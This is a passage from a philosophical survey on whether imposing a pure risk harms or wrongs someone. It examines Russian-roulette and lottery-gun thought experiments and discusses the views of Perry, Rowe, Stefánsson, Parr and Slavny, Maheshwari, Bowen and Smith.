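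Justified risks raise another difficulty. Suppose a police officer fires at a gunman who is about to kill a hostage, and misses. Placani says that violating a person's dignity is always wrong, so on her account the officer's justified shot did not harm the gunman by putting him at risk. If the bullet had hit him, it would have harmed him. It is odd that an injury can be harmful whether or not it is justified, while the risk of the same injury is harmful only if it is unjustified.

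She could appeal to Feinberg's second sense of "harm", in which harming someone means much the same as wronging them. A justified shot doesn't wrong the gunman, so it doesn't harm him in this sense. But harm in this sense can't be what makes an act wrong, because we have to know that the act is wrong before we can call it a harm.

Disrespect has a similar problem. Driving past Target's house puts her in slight danger, but nobody thinks it disrespectful, whereas it is extremely disrespectful for Shooter to point a loaded revolver at her for fun. The natural explanation is that Shooter had a duty to Target not to put her in that sort of danger for that sort of reason. If so, Shooter's act is disrespectful because it breaches that duty, and the disrespect can't explain why Shooter had the duty.

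This damages the Harm View, on which a pure risk is wrong because it is harmful, more than it damages Placani's account. She argues that the attacker acts wrongly because of his reason for acting, and only then that the wrong is also a harm. Her account is therefore less useful to a follower of Mill who wants to know whether the state may punish Shooter, because he would have to decide that Shooter wronged Target before he could count the risk as a harm. Since almost any wrong against a person shows her some disrespect, almost any such wrong would then satisfy the harm principle. Feinberg might not have objected to this, since he thought that nearly all wrongs were also harms to some extent.

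### Whether Shooter disrespected Target

Placani's main argument may not cover roulette, even though roulette looks like an obvious case for the dignity account. She limits the argument to people who aim at harm, which excludes people who aim only at a risk of harm. In her example of the latter, Martin puts obstacles on the course of a drag race to make it more exciting. He makes the race more dangerous on purpose, but he would be devastated if anybody got hurt.

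Shooter seems closer to Martin. She is content after a harmless click, and if she had wanted Target dead, she could have loaded the other five chambers. The possibility of killing Target is presumably part of the thrill, but she doesn't need Target to die to enjoy the game. Placani allows that reckless and even negligent risks can also damage people's dignity, but she doesn't try to say which ones do.

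Lazar's account of disrespect covers this kind of case better, because it requires only indifference. He infers how much people value a life from the risks they are willing to take with it. If Allie thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she will kill someone and blows up the building anyway, she must value the life at no more than 1.25 times the profit. If she thinks the chance is 1 per cent, she may value it at up to 100 times the profit, which is still disrespectful but much less so.

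The same calculation works for Shooter. If she believes that there is one chance in six of killing Target, and plays anyway, she values Target's life at no more than six times the fun of one round:

fun ≥ 1/6 × value of Target's life, so value of Target's life ≤ 6 × fun

With three rounds in the cylinder, Shooter would value Target's life at no more than twice the value of her fun. Lazar discusses a game like this and thinks that a victim who survives has suffered a more serious wrong if the gun held three bullets than if it held one. The calculation explains why, and it would be the same if Target were a baby or in a coma. Adler reached a similar verdict about a man who plays roulette with someone he despises, but on Lazar's approach Shooter doesn't have to despise Target.

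Disrespect can explain how Shooter mistreated Target better than planning or control over one's life can, but it explains less well how serious the act was. Suppose that, instead of playing, Shooter tells a stranger on a train that her housemate's life is worth no more to her than half a dozen rounds of cards. She means it, the stranger forgets it, and Target never hears about it. Shooter has put the same low value on Target's life and has expressed it to another person, but hardly anyone would think this nearly as bad as pulling the trigger, which, unlike the remark, could have killed Target.

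## The view that a risk which comes to nothing harms no one

Shooter could have killed Target in the sense that the cylinder might have stopped somewhere else. But by the time she pulled the trigger, an empty chamber was in line, so the gun was not going to hurt anyone. Some philosophers think this shows that she did not harm Target. They judge a risk ex post, by how things turned out, and hold that a risk which comes to nothing harms no one.

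Ex post theorists can accept that we often suffer harm without noticing it. A thief who empties a savings account you have forgotten about harms you, and so does a factory whose fumes are slowly scarring your lungs, because in both cases you lose something. Ex post theorists deny that a pure risk causes any such loss. They think the probability of an injury is not the kind of thing that can damage anyone, and their best arguments are about what such probabilities are.

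### Risk in a deterministic world

Perry holds that a risk can't itself be a harm because of its "peculiar epistemic character", meaning that a statement about risk is partly a statement about what we know. He argued for this in a 1995 paper, and Handfield and Pisciotta reconstruct the argument in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*

Perry begins by asking what kind of probability could make a risk harmful. Suppose the evidence supports a one-in-four chance that an act will injure someone, but the objective probability, unknown at the time, is zero. Perry thinks we would say that people reasonably believed there was a risk, but that there wasn't one. For example, a factory might leak a gas that all the evidence suggests is poisonous, until chemists discover that it is inert. The neighbours had good reason to worry, but they were never in danger. So if risk is a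 harm, it has to be objective risk.

Perry reads objective risk as a frequency and supposes that determinism is true. Identical acts in identical circumstances must then have the same result. In the narrowest class of acts like Shooter's, the frequency of death is therefore either 0 or 100 per cent, as Adler also noted. Target survived, so the frequency is zero and Shooter imposed no objective risk on her. The frequency is one in six only in a wider class that also includes trigger pulls with the round in line with the barrel.

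Perry thinks there is "nothing magical" about the class we happen to use, which counts against saying that the wider class gives the real risk. We usually use the narrowest class for which we know the frequency, so a discovery that let us use a narrower one would change the risk. But whether someone has suffered harm shouldn't depend on how much anyone has discovered.

Many physicists doubt that the world is deterministic, but the argument applies to Roulette as long as the position of the cylinder had settled the outcome before Shooter pulled the trigger. The same is true of many ordinary dangers. If today's journey puts no unusual strain on a worn brake cable, the cable's condition already determines whether it will hold. The probability that it will fail then measures people's ignorance of that condition.

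Handfield and Pisciotta accept Perry's conclusion, but they don't think his argument shows that it is incoherent to call risk a harm. A determined opponent could say that harm itself is relative to what people know. The drawback is that two people with different information could disagree about whether Shooter harmed Target and both be right.

### The passenger who flies on a Thursday

Choosing a reference class is difficult even without determinism. Suppose that half of the people who fly in defective aircraft like Bill's die in a crash, as do 5 per cent of the people who fly on a Thursday. (These figures are much too high for real aircraft.) A passenger who flies in Bill's aircraft on a Thursday belongs to both groups, one with a 50 per cent frequency of death and the other with a 5 per cent frequency.

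This is awkward for Finkelstein, who explains the harm by the passenger's preference for a safer group. If the passenger wants not to face a 50 per cent risk, Bill has frustrated her preference when we describe her as a passenger in a defective aircraft, but not when we describe her as a Thursday flyer, even though the flight is the same. Ordinary harms don't depend on our descriptions in this way. If Bill stabs a man in the leg, it hurts however we classify the stabbing.

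The natural reply is that the state of the engine matters and the day of the week doesn't. Among people who fly in defective aircraft on a Thursday, about half presumably die, so the 5 per cent figure resulted only from leaving out the engine.

That seems right, but the reason for including the engine also applies to other causes of crashes. Suppose that engines with a crack shorter than a millimetre never fail on flights of less than three hours, and that Bill's engine has a half-millimetre crack and the flight takes two hours. Nobody dies on flights like this one in aircraft like this one, so the risk was zero. We put it at 50 per cent only because nobody had measured the crack.

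The more causally relevant information we include in the figure, the closer we get to simply knowing whether this aircraft will crash. If we leave some of that information out, we need a reason. Oberdiek includes only the evidence a reasonable person would have. This is a sensible way to decide whether Bill should have taken off, because he has to act on what he can find out. But what Bill could have found out made the passenger's flight no better or worse.

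### A blank loaded by mistake

Rowe argues that risk cannot harm anyone, whether probability is understood as subjective or objective.

For subjective risk, he imagines Adam sitting on a park bench, unaware that Beth is aiming a six-shooter at him, intending to kill him. She means to load one live round but unknowingly loads a blank, then pulls the trigger. She reasonably believes that she has a one-in-six chance of killing Adam, so he is at risk in the subjective sense. But even if the gun had gone off, the blank would not have harmed him.

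Rowe concludes that the risk exists only in Beth's mind, and that a degree of belief can't set back anyone's interests. He calls this the interference objection and aims it particularly at Oberdiek's comparison of risks with traps. A trap makes a path unsafe by being on it, but Beth's belief puts nothing in the park that could make Adam's bench unsafe.

Rowe considers the reply that an interest in having safe options is nonmaterial, so it can be set back without anything affecting Adam's body or mind. Deception and betrayal seem to harm people in this way. Rowe answers that the risk must still make some option worse, and that Beth's estimate of the probability doesn't do that.

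Stefánsson, who is on the other side of the debate, points out that what is in another person's mind can sometimes matter to us. Perhaps Adam has a legitimate interest in Beth loving him, though her love would exist only in her mind. If so, Rowe's principle is too broad. But the example doesn't show that subjective risk is a harm. If Beth didn't love him, Adam would lack her affection, and the closest equivalent in the park is her willingness to kill him. That willingness may well be bad for Adam, but it isn't a probability, and it would be just as bad if she had believed that all six chambers held live rounds.

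Rowe also uses the case of the blank against Placani, and it is similar to the case of the revolver that a friend has secretly unloaded. Beth's act may affront Adam's dignity even though he is in no objective danger. So even if the affront harms him, this shows only that wrongful behaviour can harm people, not that the risk does.

### Deadly Bingo

The case of the blank doesn't count against the view that only objective risks are harmful, since people who hold that view can say that Adam was never at risk. Rowe answers them with a case he calls Deadly Bingo. Beth connects a loaded gun to a lottery machine holding twenty balls and points the gun at Adam, who again knows nothing about it. The gun fires as soon as ball 13 comes out. Rowe grants for the sake of argument that objective chances can exist in a deterministic world, so he doesn't rely on Perry's claim that determinism removes them.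 On that assumption, Adam has an objective one-in-twenty chance of being shot.

Rowe asks when the risk begins to harm Adam. It can't be when Beth sets up the machine, because there is no risk until she switches it on. It can't be when a ball comes out either, because the risk is over by then. Ball 13 makes the gun shoot Adam, and any other ball leaves him safe. So if the risk harms him at all, it must do so while the balls are tumbling.

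To test this, Rowe introduces a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work in the machine and can tell which ball will come out. The predictor doesn't touch anything, so the objective chance stays the same. Suppose the predictor sees that ball 13 will not come out and tells a guardian, whose job is to look after Adam's interests. Rowe thinks the guardian would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. If the risk were itself a harm, it would be rational for the guardian to pay something, just as she would to spare Adam a headache. Rowe compares the machine to a gun that is certainly empty.

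Some numbers help to show the force of this. Suppose that the gun would only break Adam's arm, and that the guardian would pay $20,000 to prevent a certain broken arm. Without the predictor, and if she cares only about his arm, she would pay up to a twentieth of that to stop the machine:

1/20 × $20,000 = $1,000

Now suppose that Beth runs the machine twenty times and ball 13 comes out once. Without the predictor, the guardian would pay up to $1,000 each time, or $20,000 in all. With the predictor, she would pay up to $20,000 once and nothing the other nineteen times, so the total is the same. That total is what she would pay to prevent one broken arm. Someone who thinks that exposure is a further harm has to say that she should pay more than this, and that she should pay something even when she knows that ball 7 is about to come out.

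It is not clear that a guardian who knows Adam will not be injured would pay to spare him the risk. She might want to spare him the insult of having a gun pointed at him, but she would want that just as much if the gun were empty, so Rowe's comparison lets us set the insult aside. Finkelstein would say that she should pay because Adam would rather not be in front of the machine. But if he wants this only because he wants to keep his arm intact, as Bowen would argue, the guardian already knows that he will keep it. People who would prefer Carol's healthy heart to Bao's defective one, even knowing that Bao's will last until she is forty, may still feel that a small payment is in order. Rowe's case doesn't refute them, but it makes it hard to say what the guardian would be paying for.

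Another reply is that nobody can actually predict lottery balls, and that the risk is harmful because our knowledge is imperfect. Rowe answers that this makes the risk subjective again, and so brings back the problem with the blank.

### The best possible judgement

In his 2024 reply, Stefánsson accepts that Rowe's objections work well in a deterministic world if a risk is a subjective probability or a frequency. But he thinks they fail if a risk is the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed as possible, an idea he takes from the philosopher Richard Bradley. On this view, an objective probability is the best judgement anyone could make, whether or not anyone makes it.

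This gives Stefánsson an answer to the interference objection. Nobody may ever work out Beth's risk of a heart attack, so it may not be in anyone's mind. He compares this risk to the temperature, because facts outside anyone's mind fully determine both. If the weather gets hot enough, running becomes unsafe for Beth, which may set back her interests. In the same way, he says, a high risk of a heart attack may set back her interest in safety, even if she doesn't know about it.

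He also answers the question about timing by saying that the machine begins to harm Adam as soon as Beth switches it on, provided that this creates some objective probability that it will shoot him. If a perfect predictor can tell that ball 13 won't come out, the best possible judgement is that it certainly won't, so the objective probability is zero. In that case Adam faces no risk, and Deadly Bingo can't show that objective risks are harmless.

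This is a good reply to Rowe's example, but it seems to leave very few pure risks. Suppose the world is deterministic and perfect prediction is possible. Whenever an injury isn't going to happen, the best possible judgement is that it won't. Every risk that comes to nothing then has a probability of zero, so it was never a risk. Stefánsson's claim that a pure risk can be a harm would be only vacuously true, because there would be no pure risks. Even his example would fail, because an ideal reasoner who could foresee the whole life of the woman with the heart condition would put her risk at zero.

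Stefánsson holds that pure risks can harm people whether or not the world is deterministic, so he needs perfect prediction to be impossible, at least in a deterministic world. Perhaps no instrument could measure twenty tumbling balls accurately enough to predict which will come out. The best possible judgement would then be that each ball has a one in twenty chance of coming out, even though their positions and speeds already determine which one will. A better instrument would not change this figure, so Perry's complaint that risk depends on the current state of our knowledge would not apply to it.

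But the probability would still measure a limit on knowledge. If ball 7 is bound to come out, Adam is bound to walk away unhurt, and the figure of one in twenty reflects only that nobody could have known this. That is a fact about the world, as Stefánsson says, but it is not clear why it should be bad for Adam. The comparison with temperature doesn't help much, because heat can damage a runner's body, while only the bullet, not its probability, could injure Adam. Stefánsson can say that the probability sets back Adam's interest in safety. But to be safe is just to face little enough risk, so the question is whether Adam has an interest in being safe apart from his interest in not being shot.

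Under this account, Stefánsson also has to agree with Rowe about Roulette. An ideal reasoner would know where the cylinder had stopped, so Target faced no objective risk when Shooter pulled the trigger.

### A truly random trigger

Some risks don't depend on anyone's ignorance. Suppose Beth replaces the lottery machine with a small radioactive sample and a detector, and sets the gun to fire if the detector picks up a decay in the next minute. The chance of this is 5 per cent. On the standard understanding of quantum physics, nothing in the world at the start of the minute settles whether an atom will decay during it. Nobody can predict the result, however much she knows, and there is no narrower group of cases in which the frequency is zero. Stefánsson notes that Rowe's argument from the predictor may not make sense for a process like this.

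If no decay occurs, Adam has survived an objective risk. His chance of being shot was 5 per cent before the minute began, and it fell gradually to zero as the minute passed without a decay. This is the best case for people who think that pure risks are harmful, and Perry's argument from determinism does not apply to it.

The ex post theorist now has to claim that even a real chance of injury isn't an injury or any other kind of loss. Perry supports this claim by distinguishing core interests, such as the interest in not being injured, from interests that derive from them, such as the interest in not being endangered. Derived interests are easy to multiply. If you have an interest in Shooter not endangering you, you presumably also have an interest in her not buying a revolver, and in her not making friends with people who might persuade her to buy one. The further an interest is from the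 injury itself, the less plausible it is that a setback to it harms you. Perry would count only setbacks to core interests as harms. He says that anyone who also wants to count setbacks to the interest in not being endangered can't just name that interest, but needs a moral argument that being at risk matters as much as the interests it threatens.

How we view past dangers also seems to support Perry. Suppose Adam's guardian doesn't know whether he had a painful operation yesterday that a drug then made him forget. She would hope that he hadn't, even though it makes no difference to him today. Now suppose she doesn't know whether he spent a minute yesterday on a bench beside a natural radioactive rock that had a 5 per cent chance of injuring him, but knows that it didn't injure him. There is no wrongdoer in this case, so she can't be hoping that nobody insulted him. She seems to have no reason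 to hope that he sat somewhere else, because a minute on the bench, unlike the operation, would have been no worse for him than any other minute.

If the minute was worse for Adam only because he could have been shot, then only random risks are harmful, and whether he was harmed depends on a fact that seems irrelevant to his complaint. Suppose Beth has two machines that look the same from outside, one with lottery balls and one with a radioactive sample. As far as she can tell, each has a 5 per cent chance of shooting Adam. She switches one on, and nothing happens. It would be strange if Adam had to find out which machine she had used before he could say whether she had harmed him, and just as strange if her act were worse with one machine than with the other.

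Rowe accepts that someone may find an interest that objective risks set back and that his objections do not rule out. He adds that this would be of little use in deciding how to act, because people can seldom tell whether they are imposing an objective risk, or how large it is. Drivers, surgeons and engineers can only go by their evidence. So even if the radioactive sample does harm Adam, that would explain very little about why endangering people is wrong.

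### Fear and the cost of precautions

On this view, people who escape injury may still have lost something. Perry denies that risks are harmful, but he sets aside cases in which the danger also causes severe fright, because he counts freedom from severe distress among people's core interests. Rowe likewise accepts that finding out about a risk can cause fear or anxiety, which he counts as harms separate from the risk itself.

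The case of the blank shows that the fear is separate from the risk. If Adam saw Beth pointing the gun at him, he would be just as terrified as if it held a live round, although no bullet could hit him. With the radioactive sample, he might read calmly through a minute of real danger.

Precautions also depend on what people believe. When the factory leaked the gas that turned out to be inert, some neighbours may have paid for two nights in a hotel. They were never at risk, but an ex post theorist can say that the leak harmed them because they lost money. She can say this before learning what was in the gas, since the hotel bill was the same either way. It is less clear whether the leak harmed a neighbour who sold his house in a panic after the chemists had published their findings. He is worse off too, but most people would hold him at least partly responsible for the loss.

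Such harms can be large, and they can fall on many people. Handfield and Pisciotta take from McCarthy the case of Jones, whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation while she is visiting a hospital. It slightly raises her chance of a lethal cancer, and she will not know for some time whether she has it. Suppose that the scientists exposed a thousand visitors, and that ten of them will develop the cancer. If doctors advise everyone to have a yearly scan that costs $300, twenty years of scans will cost each healthy visitor:

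20 × $300 = $6,000

The 990 people who never fall ill will together spend $5.94 million, and many of them will worry in the days before each scan. An ex post theorist can count both the expense and the worry as harm, whatever courts decide about damages for anxiety. She does not count simply having been at risk as a further harm to the 990.

Learning about a danger can also lead people to give things up. If Herington's Ava had turned down the medical training because of her heart defect and then lived for ten years, she would have lost a career to a danger that never killed her. Bao, who faced the same danger without knowing it, would have lost nothing.

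The same reasoning has an odd consequence for Roulette. If Shooter confesses and Target is terrified and moves out, then playing the game has harmed Target on the counterfactual account, since without it there would have been nothing to confess. If Shooter keeps quiet, the game has not harmed her. So whether Shooter harmed Target by pulling the trigger depends on whether Shooter tells her afterwards.

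An ex post theorist can say that Shooter still ought to confess, because Target has a right to know what sort of person she lives with and may need the information to protect herself. The confession would then be justified despite the harm it does. But this reply depends on Target's right and her future safety, and doesn't make the game itself a harm. On this view, if Shooter never tells anyone, she has not harmed Target, and any complaint Target has against her must be about something other than harm.

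## The view that imposing a risk is wrong without being a harm

People can wrong you without making you worse off. Suppose a stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, naps on the sofa and leaves everything as he found it. You lose nothing and never find out, yet most people think he has wronged you. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* mentions this kind of harmless trespass, an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, as a problem for the idea that an act wrongs someone because it goes against her interests.

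So Shooter may have wronged Target even if Target lost nothing. The wrong must be more than coming into the bedroom uninvited, because doing that to borrow a book would have been far less serious. The obvious difference is that Shooter might have killed Target, but it is hard to explain how a death that never happened can make an act wrong.

Perhaps what a person ought to do depends on her evidence. Shooter's evidence supported a one-in-six chance that she would kill Target, and she stood to gain only a moment's fun, so she ought not to have played. That seems true, but it doesn't show that Shooter wronged Target. An act can be a bad gamble without wronging anyone, as when a hiker lights a fire that might destroy a rare wild orchid. Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, points out that if Target found out, she would feel that Shooter had wronged her, not merely that Shooter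 had acted wrongly.

### Deriving the wrong of risking from the wrong of killing

Asked why Shooter should not have played, most people would say that she could have killed Target, and would not mention Target's options or dignity. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, thinks a theory should make sense of this answer. She calls a theory isolationist if it explains the wrong by something about the risk itself, such as a loss of safe options. A unificationist theory explains why risking an act is wrong by what makes the act itself wrong. She thinks the two approaches are compatible, since an act can be wrong for both kinds of reason.

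Part of her evidence is that, other things being equal, the worse an act is, the worse it is to risk it. A theorist who believes in risk harm can explain this too, by saying that a risk of death is a greater harm than an equal risk of a bruise. But the pattern also holds when there is no danger. Suppose the friend who secretly unloaded Shooter's revolver also unloaded her paintball gun. Pulling the trigger on Target still seems worse with the revolver, because Shooter believes she might kill Target. Target is equally safe in both cases, so her safety can't explain the difference.

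The connection extends beyond harms. Suppose you have promised to be a witness at a friend's wedding, and you leave home so late that you will probably miss it. The roads are empty and you arrive on time. Taking that chance was wrong for whatever reason missing the wedding would have been wrong. Parr and Slavny (2019) make this kind of argument in *What's Wrong with Risk?* against the views that pure risks are harms and that they impede autonomy. They think both views miss the close relationship between what makes an act wrong and what makes risking it wrong.

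They call their alternative the Buck Passing Account. On this account, when it is wrong to risk an act, it is wrong because the agent raises the probability of the facts that would make the act wrong. Killing Target would be wrong because, say, it would take sixty years of life from her and violate her right not to be killed. Shooter raises the probability of those facts from almost nothing to one in six by pulling the trigger. The account gets its name because it leaves the explanation of why killing is wrong to whichever theory best explains it.

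Parr and Slavny also argue that the harm and autonomy views can't explain why pure risks are wrong in a deterministic world. In such a world, as Perry argued, a risk that doesn't lead to harm was never an objective risk. The Buck Passing Account can use evidence-relative probability instead, because it is about what Shooter did, and whether her act was wrong may well depend on her evidence.

Maheshwari has two objections. One is that some of the facts that make an act wrong don't become more likely when someone risks it. Suppose that killing is sometimes wrong partly because the killer intends it. If Shooter wants Target dead, she already has that intention when she pulls the trigger, so pulling it doesn't make the intention more likely. The account would fit someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to form the intention. Similarly, the philosopher Tim Scanlon holds that an act is wrong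 if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Playing roulette with a sleeping housemate already breaks such a principle, rather than just making a breach more likely.

Parr and Slavny could reply that their account is about a set of facts taken together. The intention is certain and the death has a probability of one in six, so Shooter raises the probability of an intended killing to one in six. This reply is consistent with the wording of their account, but it is a little odd because it makes the intention count against Shooter only in proportion to the probability of death, although the intention seems to count fully as soon as she acts on it.

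Her other objection is that the account explains too little. To risk killing someone just is to make killing her more likely, so the account seems to reduce to the claim that risking is wrong because it is risking. This objection seems too harsh, since it is informative to say that drunk driving is wrong because it makes deaths more likely. Parr and Slavny do admit, though, that they rely on a basic moral claim that is difficult to defend by independent argument.

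Maheshwari instead proposes the Simple Account, which says that when it is wrong to risk an act, it is wrong because of the general moral fact that the act is wrong. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson had raised a difficulty for this idea: if no bullet was under the firing pin, Shooter did not harm Target, so her harming Target can't explain why she infringed Target's rights. Maheshwari agrees that there is no particular fact of this kind. But she thinks it is a general truth that killing is wrong, whether or not Shooter killed anyone that night. This truth applies equally if the gun was a fake and Shooter didn't know.

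The Simple Account does not determine how wrong a risk is. Killing is just as wrong whether the revolver holds one round or five, so the wrongness of killing can't explain why playing Russian roulette with five is worse. Maheshwari lets more specific explanations, including the one from the Buck Passing Account, fill in the details, and the probability has to be part of them. The Simple Account also does not determine which risks are wrong. In her example, you may offer food to a starving person despite a trivial risk of food poisoning, but not if the food is almost certain to make him ill, even though poisoning people is equally wrong in both cases.

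### The paralysis problem

Many people believe in a constraint against harming, which forbids harming one person even to bring about more good overall. The philosopher Shelly Kagan noticed that this constraint is hard to extend to risk. If it forbade only acts that cause harm, it would not forbid Roulette when the chamber turns out to be empty, so it has to cover some acts that merely risk harm. But almost everything people do carries some risk of harming someone, so extending the constraint to every risk leads to the problem of paralysis. It would forbid driving to work and making toast, and since it is a constraint, the usefulness of driving would not be enough to make it permissible.

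Maheshwari treats the problem as evidence for her approach. She argues that if the wrongness of risking harm had nothing to do with the wrongness of harming, nobody would have expected a rule against one to cover the other. That is plausible, but it also means that unificationists need to answer Kagan.

Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff describe a similar problem about rights. If everyone has a right not to be exposed to any risk by others, then a person who leaves the house infringes the rights of everyone she walks or drives past. Theorists of rights against risk have proposed several solutions.

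### Rights against risk

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives three reasons to think that Roulette infringes a right. No amount of fun for Shooter could justify what she does. Target or a bystander may use force to stop her. And punishing her would be legitimate if she had no strong reason or excuse. The simplest explanation is that people have a right that others not subject them to a risk of harm, which Smith calls the Risk Thesis.

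But making toast could start a fire that kills a neighbour, and the neighbour has no right that you eat your bread untoasted. Smith puts the chance at one in billions or less, so a natural response is to say that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. Now let Shooter put one round in one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, pick a revolver at random, spin the cylinder and pull the trigger. The probability that she kills Target is:

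1/100,000 × 1/6 = 1/600,000

This risk is below the threshold, so Target would have no right against it. With enough revolvers, the risk would fall below that of making toast. Even then, Shooter could not justify the game by how fun it is, and a third housemate would still be permitted to knock the gun out of her hand. Robert Nozick and Thomson discussed this kind of low-risk roulette.

McCarthy returns to the Risk Thesis and accepts that making toast infringes the neighbour's right. He thinks this implication is acceptable because people may sometimes infringe rights. For example, if you fall suddenly ill and the only drug that will save you belongs to someone you have no time to ask, you may take it, even though this infringes her right. On his view, you may infringe a right when your reasons sufficiently outweigh the burden on its holder. He also thinks his view deals better with risks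 spread over many people. Smith finds it jarring that a preference for toast over bread could outweigh a right. Thomson resisted the popular idea that rights are trumps but suggested that they might still be high cards, and even a right of that strength should not give way to such a minor preference.

McCarthy still has to explain why making toast is permissible and playing low-risk roulette is not. Following a suggestion of Thomson's, he appeals to intention. Someone who plays roulette means to impose a risk of death, while someone who makes toast only foresees one. Smith gives two counterexamples, which suggest that intention doesn't make the difference. In the first, a man's toaster is broken, and a third party offers to make him toast if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He has no wish to endanger anyone, but that hardly makes playing any better. In the second, a man who doesn't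 want toast switches on the toaster only to impose a tiny risk on his neighbour. His motives are nasty, but if the neighbour broke his fingers to stop him, or even smashed the toaster, our sympathies would shift to the man.

Nozick earlier suggested that driving, mining and running trains differ from low-risk roulette because they have value for society and are a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone owned a toaster. In Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*, a village treats something like low-risk roulette as an important custom, but its importance to the village does little to make it better.

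### What could easily have happened

Bowen starts from the interest theory of rights, on which you have a right against someone only if, and because, your well-being matters enough to place her under a duty to you. Shooter didn't affect Target's well-being, so the usual version of the theory gives Target no right. Bowen revises the theory by adding the Safety Condition, on which you have a right that someone not do something only if her doing it could easily leave you worse off, by enough to place her under a duty not to do it.

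He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. One ball lies at the bottom of a hole and another balances on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but a breath of wind would have knocked the second off. Target's life was like the ball on the cone. A slightly different spin would have put the round in line with the barrel, so there is a close possible world in which Shooter plays and Target dies. Under the Safety Condition, we compare that world with one in which Shooter stays in bed. Target loses the rest of her life in that comparison, which explains why her right is so stringent even though she actually lost nothing.

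The condition also covers people whom a wrong accidentally helps. Suppose an airline attendant refuses to let a passenger board because he dislikes her, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on it. She is far better off than if she had boarded, but the crash could easily not have happened, and then she would have missed her flight.

Bowen considers comparing what happened with what would *normally* have happened, but rejects the idea because of a case in which assassination agencies always send killers in pairs, so that if one fails, the other shoots at once. On this comparison, the first killer wouldn't violate the victim's rights, because she would normally have died anyway. Bowen thinks he clearly does violate them, and a world in which neither killer shoots is close enough to explain why.

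Bowen puts safety into the theory of rights, rather than saying that Shooter harmed Target by making her life less safe, because he doesn't believe that risk is harmful. He admits that he would pay little, if anything, to avoid a risk that he knew was not going to lead to injury, which is also what Rowe expects of Adam's guardian. He concludes that close worlds may stop mattering to people's rights once everyone knows that they won't come about. In his view, a duty to keep others safe is mainly a duty of care, and someone who could easily have hurt you was not careful enough with you, even if you escaped.

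The condition has some trouble with the secretly unloaded revolver. If the friend unloads it every evening without fail, no close world contains a gunshot, so Shooter violates no right of this kind by pulling the trigger. Bowen could say that Shooter still acts wrongly relative to her evidence. But Target would probably feel as wronged as if the gun had been loaded, and the Simple Account explains that reaction better.

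The Safety Condition also has difficulty with probability, because it is satisfied if Target dies in one close world, however many there are in which she lives. This helps with the 100,000 revolvers, since Shooter could easily have picked up the loaded one. But the condition gives no reason to think that five rounds in one cylinder are worse than one, because Target's loss in the relevant world is the same. Oberdiek's account has similar trouble ranking deadly traps. Ordinary driving seems to satisfy the condition too. A commuter driving at 30 miles an hour passes within a few feet of people on the pavement, and a twitch of the steering wheel could kill one of them, so there seems to be a close world in which that happens.

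Bowen calls this kind of problem overgeneration. In his example, a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient who will die without surgery. If the bleeding could have stopped by a small miracle, there is a close world in which the patient would have been better off without the operation, but he has no right that the surgeon not operate. Bowen tries to rule out such cases by appealing to other features of closeness, or to other conditions that a right must meet, since the Safety Condition is only a necessary one. So the distinction between drivers and people who play roulette depends largely on those other conditions.

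### How abnormal the injury would be

Smith's proposal is directly relevant to the twitch of the wheel. He thinks "risk" can legitimately mean either probability or what he calls normic risk, which depends on how abnormal it would be for the action to result in the harm. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it needs a special explanation.

If one of the 100,000 revolvers goes off and kills Target, the death needs no special explanation. The round had to be in some chamber, and that chamber was as normal a place for it as any other. Smith compares this to a lottery, where every sequence of numbers is extremely improbable but none needs more explanation than the rest. If a neighbour dies because somebody made toast, however, there must be a further explanation, perhaps involving faulty wiring and a reason nobody put out the fire.

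Smith makes this more precise by ranking possible worlds by normalcy, with the most normal at zero. The abnormality of a harm, given an action, is the difference in rank between the most normal worlds where the action leads to the harm and the most normal worlds where the action takes place. In Roulette the difference is zero, however many revolvers there are, so the normic risk is as high as it can be. For making toast the difference is large. Smith claims that people have a right that others not impose a high normic risk of harm on them, which low-risk roulette infringes but making toast does not.

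He tentatively suggests that the reason people would have such a right has to do with responsibility. If making toast kills someone, the death is partly due to things the cook wasn't aware of and couldn't control, so he isn't fully responsible for it. Shooter would be fully responsible for Target's death, even with 100,000 revolvers. This is plausible, but it seems to explain how much we should blame people when things go wrong better than it explains what they owe others beforehand.

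Probability still matters on Smith's view. He grants that Roulette is worse with one revolver than with 100,000, and notes that someone could accept a right against high probabilities as well as one against high normic risk. A defender of the view probably needs both rights. Otherwise, adding four more rounds to the cylinder would not affect whether Shooter infringed a right, since the normic risk was already at its maximum.

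A harder case for Smith is an ordinary activity that carries a lottery-like risk. Suppose a manufacturer announces that one of the billion bottles of lemonade it sold last year contains a deadly poison, and that nobody can tell which. You pour a guest a glass from one of the bottles without mentioning this. If she dies, her death needs no more explanation than Target's would, because the poisoned bottle had to be somewhere. So on Smith's account the normic risk is at its maximum, and you infringe her right. But the chance of killing her is about the same as with toast, and it isn't obvious that pouring the lemonade is much worse than making toast. Some people will think it is, which gives them some reason to accept Smith's account.

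It is also difficult to say what counts as part of the action. A death caused by worn brakes needs a special explanation if we describe the driver's act as driving to work, but not if we describe it as driving with badly worn brakes. Smith acknowledges that different descriptions can give different risks and that a complete theory would need a principled way to choose a description, so his account faces some of the trouble with reference classes.

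*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that most decisions involve uncertainty and change, which make both normalcy and modal closeness, the idea behind the Safety Condition, unacceptable as measures of risk in any normative theory of decision-making. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson object that normalcy doesn't capture how risks add up. A man who lives next to a thousand faulty appliances seems to be in more danger than a man who lives next to one, but if a fire from any of them would be equally abnormal, a fire from at least one of the thousand would be just as abnormal. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026), Smith replies that reinterpreting his theory avoids such criticisms to an extent.

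### Having someone at your mercy

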